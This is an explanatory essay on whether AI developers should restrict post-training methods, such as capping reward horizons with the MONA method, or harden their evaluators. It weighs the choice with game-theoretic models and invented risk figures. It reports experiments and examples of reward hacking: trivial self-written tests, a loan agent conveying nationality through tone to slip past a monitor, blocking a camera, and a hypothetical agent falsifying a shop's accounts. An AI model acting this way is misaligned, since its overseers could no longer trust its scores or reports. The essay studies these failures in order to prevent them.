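# Restricting how AI systems are trained: what one developer can do alone and what needs agreement

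## Outcomes, processes, horizons and evaluators

Companies build today's advanced AI systems in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. During post-training, the developer gives the model tasks, scores what it does, and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training turns a text predictor into an agent, a system that writes software, operates a computer or runs experiments over many steps.

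Some researchers want limits on post-training because they worry that a system that learns from the results of long tasks will learn to do whatever scores well, which can include deceiving the scorer. Such limits may make a developer's models less capable or cost it money, while rivals who ignore them carry on as before. A common argument is that limits on training help only if most frontier developers adopt them, whereas any developer can improve its own scoring alone, so effort should go into scoring. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train models at or near the highest current capability. Judging the argument requires clear definitions of a few terms that people in the field use loosely.

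### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

The method at issue is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and an algorithm adjusts it based on the result. Researchers call one attempt an episode, a rollout or a trajectory. At each step, the model receives information about its surroundings and acts on it, perhaps by typing a command or sending a message. A person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm then alters the model slightly to make the choices behind high scores more likely. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes one popular algorithm that has the model attempt the same question several times, then favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Developers therefore like tasks they can copy. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of a thousand agents, each trying to add the same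 missing feature to its own copy of a piece of software.

Suppose a developer wants an agent that raises a shop's yearly profit. The shop is probably a simulation, because nobody can copy a real shop a thousand times and wait a year. The agent sets prices, orders stock and writes advertisements.

Under **outcome-based training**, the developer rewards the system for the result its actions produce, however it got there. Here the reward is the profit in December, and every decision since January shares the credit. Real systems learn in a similar way. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates graphical interfaces, describes a scheme in which each turn's credit comes from the return of the whole trajectory. A tap on the wrong button in a successful run gets the same credit as the taps that helped, and this error averages out only over many runs.

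Under **process-based training**, the developer rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of that step, not its later consequences. For example, if an agent proposes halving the price of umbrellas, the overseer reads the proposal and gives it a mark, which is the whole reward for that step. The mark doesn't change if the umbrellas then fail to sell. The overseer should still think about the future when marking, but must rely on their own foresight to do so.

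An agent that learns this way can still serve a distant goal. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year but has no idea how. An AI that cares only about the immediate reward for its next suggestion could help them do it, provided they can recognise a good next step even if they couldn't have thought of it. But Carlsmith grants that for some tasks people may be unable to supervise the steps at all, and that training directly on the long-term result may work better.

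Reviewing steps does not by itself make training process-based. If the reviewer waits until December, looks at the accounts, and only then marks January's proposals, the marks reflect the results and the training is outcome-based, whatever the developer calls it. For this reason, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, rules out approval that draws on direct observation of what an action led to. It also matters how far forward the credit runs. If the reviewer marks every proposal promptly but the algorithm credits January's proposal with the sum of all the marks up to December, an agent can gain by proposing, in January, a reporting format that makes all its later proposals look better. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step exploits like this even with a reward at every step.

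### Horizon, and the lengths people confuse with it

The **horizon** of a training method is the span of steps or time over which later results can affect the reward for an earlier action. In the usual mathematics, the algorithm credits an action at step *i* with

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … , up to the last step T,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the horizon is one step. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps later still counts at about 37% of its value, and one five hundred steps later at less than 1%. At γ = 1 the horizon is the whole episode.

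A step has no fixed duration. Farquhar and colleagues define it as ending at a reward, or at a response from the environment that the model could take into account. A single command is a step, and so is a forty-page business plan if the agent delivers it all at once. This is one reason it is hard to write a rule based on horizons.

People confuse three other lengths with horizon. The most common in the news is the length of a task, usually measured by how long a person would take to do it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that the claim covered work that would take a skilled researcher several days. The "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, is also a task length. AI Engineer (2026), in its write-up of a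 conference talk, explains that a sixteen-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take *people* sixteen hours, and the agent itself may take much less or much more time.

The length of a training episode is how long one attempt lasts during training, measured in steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or hours. An episode can be much shorter than the full task. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce published research papers, which can take it more than twelve hours. Full attempts were too slow to train on, so the team stopped each one at a time limit, such as two hours, had a judge model score the unfinished code, and raised the limit in stages. A simulator can also cover a long period in much less time. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), the founders of the London company General Reasoning, describe a test in which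 agents bet on a year of football matches using historical data.

An episode's length usually limits the horizon. To get around this, Taylor and Taylor recommend a second model, called a critic, that estimates how an episode will end while it is still running. Training then doesn't have to wait for the final result, and can reward an hour of activity for a result expected next month.

The last consideration is how far into the future the finished system's goals extend, which the length of its training episodes does not settle. In Carlsmith's example, developers train models to be harmless in exchanges that last minutes, in which a user asks for something, the model answers, and the answer is scored. Yet the developers want the model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years.

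Researchers disagree about whether *unwanted* long-range goals can arise in the same way. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a system trained on week-long episodes should learn to seek a high score at the end of the week, which is very different from wanting to seize power. He concedes that deception on short tasks might generalise to long ones, but he doesn't think this would happen by default. Carlsmith thinks training for long-term goals makes scheming more likely, whether that training uses long episodes or short ones designed to instil such goals. If he is right about short episodes, a cap on horizon would remove the danger from long episodes but not from short ones that instil long-term goals.

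### Reward hacking and the evaluator

An **evaluator** is whatever scores a system's behaviour in training or testing: a person, a test suite, a reward model (a model that predicts how people would score an answer) or another AI. **Reward hacking** is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A system can do this without malice or much intelligence if what the evaluator measures differs from what the designers want.

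Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking by the number of steps it takes. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion because users rate agreement highly has hacked its reward in one step. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the high return only in combination. In the shop, the agent might take over the bookkeeping in March, which would look helpful to a reviewer who checked that step alone, and then in November record next year's orders as this year's sales.

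Their experiment with a small language model shows that "long" in this debate can mean as few as two steps. In the first step, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and earned reward if the tests were correct. In the second, it wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. No one scored whether the tests covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that exploited this by writing correct but trivial tests, all with the same right answer, and then a program that passed them. The model scored high in training but low on a separate, thorough set of tests.

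Longer horizons make things worse, partly because an early action can interfere with the instruments that will score a later one, and an agent that gets credit for the later score has an incentive to interfere. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while an agent with a one-step horizon has an incentive to control only the present ones. Those include the approval it is about to receive, so it may still try to fool the reviewer. The number of possible strategies also grows with the horizon, and more of them lead to situations that no person has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that baffled top players during its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly,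 so a baffling strategy that wins is a good strategy. The shop's accounts define success much less exactly, so an overseer who sees a baffling strategy produce an excellent result may be unable to tell whether the strategy was brilliant or fraudulent.

Developers can respond in two ways. One is a **training restriction**, a rule on the method of training, such as a cap on the horizon or a ban on rewards that depend on real-world results. MONA, the method in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, is a training restriction that uses a one-step horizon and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. The other is **evaluator hardening**, or making the evaluator harder to satisfy with behaviour its designers would reject. For the shop, this could mean surprise stock counts or a second AI that reads the agent's messages to customers.

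Developers already routinely take small steps to make training harder to game. Liu and colleagues blocked their agent's access to each paper's official code so that it could not copy the answer. They also trained against a different judge model from the one that scores the public benchmark, partly so that the agent would not learn the official judge's quirks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a bolder approach for tasks without a clear right answer. The model being trained also acts as the judge, using written criteria, and learns to judge better as it learns to perform. The developer calls the resulting scores highly robust, but such a judge may share the blind spots of the system it is judging.

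Capping the horizon does not prevent one-step hacks, and a hardened evaluator stops only behaviour that it can detect or that its designers foresaw. A developer can use both measures, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining their method with better oversight.

"Evaluator" can mean either something that scores a model's behaviour in order to train it or a person who checks a developer. Shah uses the second sense in the 80,000 Hours interview, recommending "third-party evaluators" with enough access to a company to audit its practices, and some proposals use the term "embedded evaluators". These people are better called **outside assessors**. A developer can do the engineering work of hardening an evaluator without telling anyone, but it has to give outside assessors access to the company.

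### How long training episodes run in 2026

No frontier developer appears to have published the length of its training episodes. What exists is a scatter of academic figures, remarks and hints.

The firmest numbers on how long attempts last come from published research, and they are small. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained what it calls a long-horizon agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The average episode ran to 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens. A full round of 2,880 attempts, including training, took 28 minutes on average, so a typical attempt must have been shorter than that. *KLong* also uses the phrase "long-horizon", but its two-hour cut-off is of a different order of magnitude. For frontier models, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* offers a guess of about a million output tokens for an attempt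 at a task near the limit of the model's ability. The guess dates from the era of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. At an assumed hundred tokens a second, a million tokens would take just under three hours. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its reinforcement learning in terms of context windows and length penalties, which limit text rather than time.

Shah's comments are the closest thing to a statement from inside a frontier developer, but there are two versions of them. In the transcript, he predicts that developers will not train over year-long trajectories, but "maybe" will do so "over a week or a month at most". The episode summary, posted by the host, Robert Wiblin, describes current practice instead: "for now, we're running it over a week at most". The transcript is better evidence of what Shah said. He also stressed there that he was speaking for himself, so neither version is a disclosure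 by Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model trained for long-running tasks and notes that the actions of such models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". These are running times in use. OpenAI may also train on episodes that last for weeks, but it gives no figure for training. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, developers also hope that practice on millions of shorter, checkable tasks will teach a model to keep working on an open-ended problem for weeks. If they are right, a model could work for weeks without ever having trained on an episode that long.

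The trend in the length of training tasks is clearer than their current length. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicted that laboratories would turn to tasks that take hours or days to return a result as existing tasks stopped yielding gains. Taylor and Taylor list practical obstacles to training on such tasks: a noisier learning signal, rewards that arrive too late to show which decision earned them, and expensive chips that sit idle while an attempt finishes. Their company is working to remove all of these obstacles.

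## The argument from asymmetry, premise by premise

The case for putting effort into evaluators instead of training restrictions has four premises:

1. Restraint in training is costly to the developer that adopts it.
2. Restraint by one developer does little for overall safety.
3. One developer can harden its evaluators alone, and gains by doing so.
4. Agreement on restraint is hard to reach and hard to keep.

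So people who want safer AI should put their effort into evaluators.

"Restraint" here means keeping to a training restriction, such as a cap on horizon. Most economic research on competition between AI developers is about restraint in the sense of slowing down, so it applies here only to the extent that a training restriction makes a developer slower or its models less capable.

Each premise is plausible, but premise 2 is about how restraint affects everyone's safety, while premise 3 is about how hardening affects the developer. A fair comparison would look at how each measure affects both everyone's safety and the developer.

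### Paying for safety and losing ground

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from OpenAI, explain why developing AI responsibly costs money. Testing and research use staff and time that could have gone toward an earlier launch. A safety limit can make a product worse, as a speed limit does to a self-driving car, or rule out a profitable product. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by using a safer method. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI warned that any such tax may discourage developers from using the safer method, although in its own experiment the safer method, rewarding each step of a solution, worked better than rewarding the final answer.

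A slower developer may also lose ground to its rivals. How much this matters depends on how large an advantage being first brings. Askell and colleagues point out that the advantage is sometimes small, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing. They describe their analysis as covering pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

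An agreement that bound every developer would not make testing any cheaper, but nobody would lose ground by keeping to it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has a model that separates the two costs. Three developers choose how much computing power to put into research. They share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize, which an early arrival makes them likelier to win. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard (for small risks, nearly the same thing as the probability of catastrophe) by at least

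N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the link between arriving early and winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that binds all three, the threshold is just r, or 0.25%, because one of them will win the prize however slowly they all go.

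Half a percentage point of the difference arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. Gan didn't measure any of this, and chose κ so that the developers in the model would race at a speed fixed in advance. The formula still shows which part of the loss an agreement would remove, and that this part grows as rivals join the race.

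### Weakest links and best shots

People who accept the argument often think that training restraint is useless if even one developer abandons it, and that a better evaluator is an invention everyone can use. Economists have studied both patterns. They call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it, and they traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and best-shot goods, where the largest does.

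The economist Scott Barrett later sorted global problems in much the same way. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the standard examples. A single country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world. Smallpox could return from any country that failed to eliminate it, so eradication required every country to succeed. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions.

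Even if restraint were a weakest-link good, like smallpox eradication, and evaluators were a best-shot good, like asteroid deflection, voluntary contributions would supply evaluators less reliably than the argument supposes. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and by more for best-shot goods. A participant who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the level for itself as well, and nobody else can make up the difference. With a best-shot good, one contribution is enough, so everybody can wait for someone else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on human subjects and found strong support.

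Resources is more optimistic about the asteroid, arguing that the stakes would be high enough for one country to pay the whole bill. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, grants that a country may gain more than it spends on such a project, but still expects too little to be done because leaders would rather that someone else paid. Hirshleifer's result also offers little reassurance if a participant doesn't want the good at all, since a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to contribute.

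In the case of evaluators, a published method for catching reward hacking is a best-shot good, because every developer can use the best published method. But it protects people only from the systems of developers who use it. Developers also have a commercial reason to use a good method and much less reason to publish it, so the knowledge may stay private.

That commercial reason has limits too. A shop owner wants an agent that makes a profit without forging the accounts, so a developer that prevents forgery has a better product to sell. But Askell and colleagues note that markets reward safety only when customers can judge it, and few customers can judge an advanced AI system. Markets also do little about harm to people who are not customers. A developer therefore gains most from hardening its evaluators against failures that its customers would notice and suffer from, and gains less from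 hardening them against the deception that most worries safety researchers, which is the kind nobody notices.

### Five developers: an invented example

This example uses invented figures. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%. Restraint cuts a developer's chance to 2%, and hardening its evaluators cuts it to 5%. If one developer adopts restraint and the others change nothing, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9⁴, or 35.7%. The same method gives the rest of the table.

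| Number of developers that adopt the measure | Total risk with restraint | Total risk with hardening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| One | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| Two | 30.0% | 34.2% |
| Three | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| Four | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Five | 9.6% | 22.6% |

Restraint by one developer removes four-fifths of that developer's risk, but the total falls by only about five percentage points because the other four developers are as dangerous as before. Hardening by one developer is limited for the same reason, since a developer's evaluator scores only its own models. With either measure, a single adopter achieves between a sixth and a fifth of what all five would achieve together.

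On these figures, every adopter lowers the total, each by slightly more than the one before, so restraint isn't a weakest-link good either. The closest of Barrett's examples is climate change, where everyone's contribution counts and no single one is enough.

The advantage of hardening is that rivals may copy it. If two developers harden their evaluators, the total falls to 34.2%, which is lower than with restraint by one. If all five do, it falls to 22.6%, slightly lower than with restraint by three. A developer has a reason to harden its evaluators if it sees that doing so made a rival's product more reliable, but a reason to avoid restraint if it sees a restrained rival lose customers. The asymmetry between the measures is in their cost and how readily others copy them, not in whom they protect.

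So far the rivals have ignored the lone adopter. Suppose instead that they see its restraint as an opening and take more risks, until each has an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 38.5%, and more than half of the benefit is gone. If each rival's risk reaches about 11.9%, no benefit is left, so an increase of less than two points by each of the four rivals cancels the adopter's eight-point cut.

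Rivals could also take less risk, and if each cut its risk to 9%, the total would be 32.8%. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the ratio of the prize to what a developer keeps if it doesn't win. Starting from a level race among N developers, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if that ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 3 for three developers and 15 for five. Gan's baseline ratio equals the threshold for three, so a small act of restraint provokes no response, though a large one makes rivals slow part of the way.

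An experiment with human subjects gives some reason to expect the milder response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants in pairs. In each round, participants chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also raised a participant's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and they tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. If companies behave this way, rivals that pull ahead of a restrained developer may become more careful. The evidence is weak, though. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. Participants also put only themselves at risk, whereas a catastrophe would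 hurt everyone.

Hardening can also provoke a reaction, first from the developers that do it. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, developers use some of the extra safety to go faster. A 25% improvement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but because everyone speeds up, the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, speeding up cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. If it cancelled 30% of the reduction that the five invented developers got from hardening, each would have a 6.5% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 5%, and the total risk would be 28.5% instead of 22.6%.

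### Shared flaws and a distant leader

The five chances may not be independent. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the same hidden flaw could exist in all of them. In the extreme case, the flaw would cause a catastrophe at all five developers or at none, and the total risk would be 10% instead of 41.0%. The total would stay at 10% if up to four developers adopted restraint, because the flaw would remain in the other models, and would fall to 2% only if all five did. In this case, restraint is a true weakest-link good. Hardening is too, but its adoption by all five would lower the total to 5% instead of 2%.

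Finding a flaw is also more valuable when rivals' systems share it, because the developer whose evaluator catches it can help its rivals by publishing the finding. This is the best case for the view that one developer's work on evaluators can protect everyone, but it depends on the developer telling its rivals and on the rivals acting on the information.

Now suppose that the risks are independent but one developer is far ahead. Its more capable systems have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other four developers have 4% each, for a total of 40.5%. If restraint cuts the leader's risk to a fifth, as in the first example, the total falls to 20.2%. If hardening halves the leader's risk, the total falls to 27.8%. The same restraint by one of the other four would lower the total only to 38.6%. The claim that one developer's restraint does little is wrong when that developer carries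 most of the risk.

Such a leader can also hold back more easily. Askell and colleagues observe that the further ahead a company is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a model of two firms. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the cautious equilibrium, the follower never stops racing, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

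The leader can restrict its training alone only while it is ahead. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, though that figure largely reflects the model's assumptions about how far behind the follower starts and how fast it catches up. A permanent training restriction would have to stay in place after the leader had lost its lead.

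### Whether an agreement could hold

How hard it would be to agree on restraint depends on what each developer would do if it expected its rivals to keep the agreement. Game theorists distinguish two situations, which I illustrate below with invented payoffs (higher is better for the developer).

| The developer | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
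| Restrains itself | Restrains itself | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Restrains itself | Races | 0 | 0 |

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. In an **assurance game**, also known as a stag hunt, a developer does best by restraining itself if its rival does too, and races only because it fears being the only one to hold back. Askell and colleagues express the choice as an inequality. Cooperation is rational if

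p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability that the rival will cooperate, a is the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff from cooperating alone, c the payoff from exploiting a cooperative rival, and d the payoff when neither cooperates. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is never true, so trust alone is no help. With the assurance payoffs, it becomes 4p > 2p + 1, and restraint is rational as soon as the developer thinks its rival more than 50% likely to join in.

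Anything that raises p, a or b, or lowers c or d, makes cooperation more attractive. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. A company gains little by departing from the standard for USB connectors, because its product wouldn't fit most devices, so c is low. A manufacturer that switched to lead-free solder to meet European rules had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because the rules kept those competitors' products out of the market, so b is not too low. Changes like these can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If customers deserted a reckless developer whenever a careful one was available, c in the prisoner's dilemma might fall from 4 to 2. The inequality would then hold whenever p was above 50%, as in the assurance game.

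Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and that signatories said no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but in both games restraining yourself alone is the worst outcome, and players would be better off with an agreement that held. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would still race when it was sure that its rivals would not. Askell and colleagues leave open whether developers face a collective action problem at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing isn't in a participant's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race.

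In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race or show restraint depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are equilibria, as in an assurance game. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms in the model know how high the risk is, but real developers don't know and disagree about it.

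Cooperation is harder when nobody knows where the danger begins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes research by Barrett and Dannenberg on countries trying to stay below a catastrophic level of emissions. If everyone knows the level, the countries are in a coordination game much like the assurance game. If they don't, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A cap on training horizon has this problem, because nobody knows how long a horizon is too long.

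Even developers that want an agreement must be able to tell whether others are keeping it. Askell and colleagues think that cooperation is easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly, because they can build trust and punish cheating. But they think very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A training method is even easier to hide than a capability, because customers never see it.

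These are good reasons to expect an agreement on training to be difficult, but it could still be worth attempting because it would achieve more than hardening. In the first invented example, restraint by all five developers lowers the total risk by 31.3 percentage points, and hardening by all five lowers it by 18.3. An attempt at agreement would need about a 58% chance of success to be the better choice if hardening were certain to spread to all five, and about a 22% chance if hardening would spread to only two. This comparison assumes that a failed attempt achieves nothing and that effort spent on one measure can't be spent on the other. The second assumption is doubtful, since the engineers who build evaluators are mostly not the people who would negotiate an agreement.

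## What restraint costs the developer that adopts it

The argument for evaluators depends on restraint being a significant sacrifice for the developer. If a developer lost nothing by rewarding steps instead of results, or by capping the horizon, it could do so without an agreement. Early experiments suggested that developers lose little or nothing by rewarding steps, at least in mathematics.

### Marking the working in mathematics

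Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with feedback on either the final answer alone or each line of the working. Both methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and feedback on answers needed less labelling. But a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and to prevent this the team needed either feedback on the steps or a reward model whose scores resembled that feedback. Their best results reduced wrong answers from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

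About six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported that rewarding steps worked better on harder problems from mathematics competitions. People marked about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions, and the team trained one reward model on those marks and another on final answers alone. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems. The one trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, but a smaller and better controlled comparison also favoured steps. Lightman and colleagues claimed a negative alignment tax because the safer method had performed better.

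That claim has a narrow scope because the team used its reward models only to choose among finished attempts, not to train the model that wrote them. The team also worked in a subject where an expert can check each step before seeing the result, which isn't possible with a decision like a shop's choice to drop a supplier. Marking 800,000 steps also costs money, whereas checking a final answer costs almost nothing.

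*DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows how much a model can improve when it is trained with rewards that simple rules can compute. The model, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. During training, the model's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

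The DeepSeek team had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found steps hard to define in general reasoning. They were also hard to mark, because automatic marking was not good enough and marking by people did not scale. The team warned that a model in training will learn to exploit the model that scores its steps, so the developer has to keep retraining the scorer. It still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested, but thought they were not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. Developers' preference for process-based training was fading by then, for reasons covered in the next section.

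DeepSeek's success suggests that a ban on outcome rewards would have sacrificed considerable capability. It is much weaker evidence that a cap on horizon would have done the same. R1-Zero got no reward, and no response from its environment, until it had finished its answer. The whole solution, however long, therefore counted as a single step, and R1-Zero could have learned in the same way under a one-step cap.

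### How MONA works

MONA, which appeared in the same month as *DeepSeek-R1*, is such a cap. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval": the training algorithm looks only at the present step, and an overseer does the looking ahead. Each step of training goes like this:

1. The agent takes an action, such as proposing a new supplier for the shop.
2. It receives whatever reward the action earns at once. For most intermediate steps this is zero.
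3. The overseer estimates how much the action has improved the prospects of the whole task, without seeing what happens next, and gives a second reward for that.
4. The algorithm makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of the two rewards, and nothing that happens later changes the credit.

If an agent takes over the shop's bookkeeping in March so that it can falsify the accounts in November, its reward in March depends only on what the overseer thinks of its request to do the bookkeeping, not on November's profit. The agent can still follow a long plan if the overseer approves of the steps. It may also already know a good deal about planning, since language models that learned only to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

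The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps were credited for rewards from later ones.

The first environment was the programming exercise described earlier, in which the model writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. The MONA model scored lower in training than the model it was compared with, but higher on the separate, thorough tests. It isn't entirely clear why it didn't write trivial tests, since trivial tests are correct and the first step supposedly rewarded only correctness. When the podcast host Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, Lindner said he thought the model grading the tests also tended to score thorough tests higher, although its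 instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this realistic, since a human overseer would find ten near-identical tests odd even without knowing why the agent wrote them. But the team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness, so the experiment shows MONA working with an evaluator that already had some preference for good behaviour.

In the second environment, the agent rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the rewritten version. Another model penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training soon stopped mentioning nationality, yet it scored higher than an agent could without that information, because it had learned to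 convey nationality through its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but emphasised her thin margin when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and switching the nationalities didn't change its results.

The third environment was a simple grid game, which allowed more steps. The agent earns a point for each move that pushes a box into a hole and loses a hundredth of a point for each move that doesn't. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that uses one of the two boxes to block the camera's view can score with both. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to find this trick, while an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box as intended.

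That last result depended on accurate approval from the overseer. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the trick. The estimates came from a policy that already played the game properly, so the overseer already had the solution. This is the easiest case for MONA and the one in which a developer has least use for an AI.

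### What the developer gives up

In the first two environments, the restrained agent scored lower largely because it did not cheat. Whether that is a loss depends on what the developer wanted. A developer that wants working programs gets a better product from MONA. A lender that must ignore nationality loses nothing it was entitled to, but a lender that cares only about accuracy loses a great deal, since cash flow alone gives the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gives it every time. Customers may also compare models by scores that a model can hack, which would make the restrained developer look worse even when its product is better.

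Farquhar and colleagues also expect that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. It will miss some excellent strategies that no overseer would have approved, like AlphaGo's baffling move.

The developer also needs an overseer to judge each step before the result is known, whereas outcome-based training uses results that the environment produces as a by-product of the task. Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing that judgement, from the safest to the most permissive. The safest is to approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less strict overseer, like the one in the main experiments, asks how useful the step would be to the agent. More permissive options are to consult a prediction market, commission a team of researchers, or simulate the rest of the task. The most permissive is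 to wait for the real result, which makes the training outcome-based again.

A developer could save money by moving down this list, but doing so can bring the original problem back. In one test, instead of having the overseer judge a loan summary, the team scored it by the result a fixed copy of the model got when acting on it. The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed copy would respond to nationality without being told what it was.

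A developer can also relax the cap itself, by letting credit flow back over a few steps and relying on approval for everything beyond them. In the grid game, lengthening the horizon tended to improve performance but also made the trick more common. Making each step longer reduces the number of judgements MONA needs and gives the agent more freedom, but a step has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small for the agent to do something unacceptable within it. Farquhar and colleagues think this could be a severe constraint for very capable systems, but nobody knows how severe.

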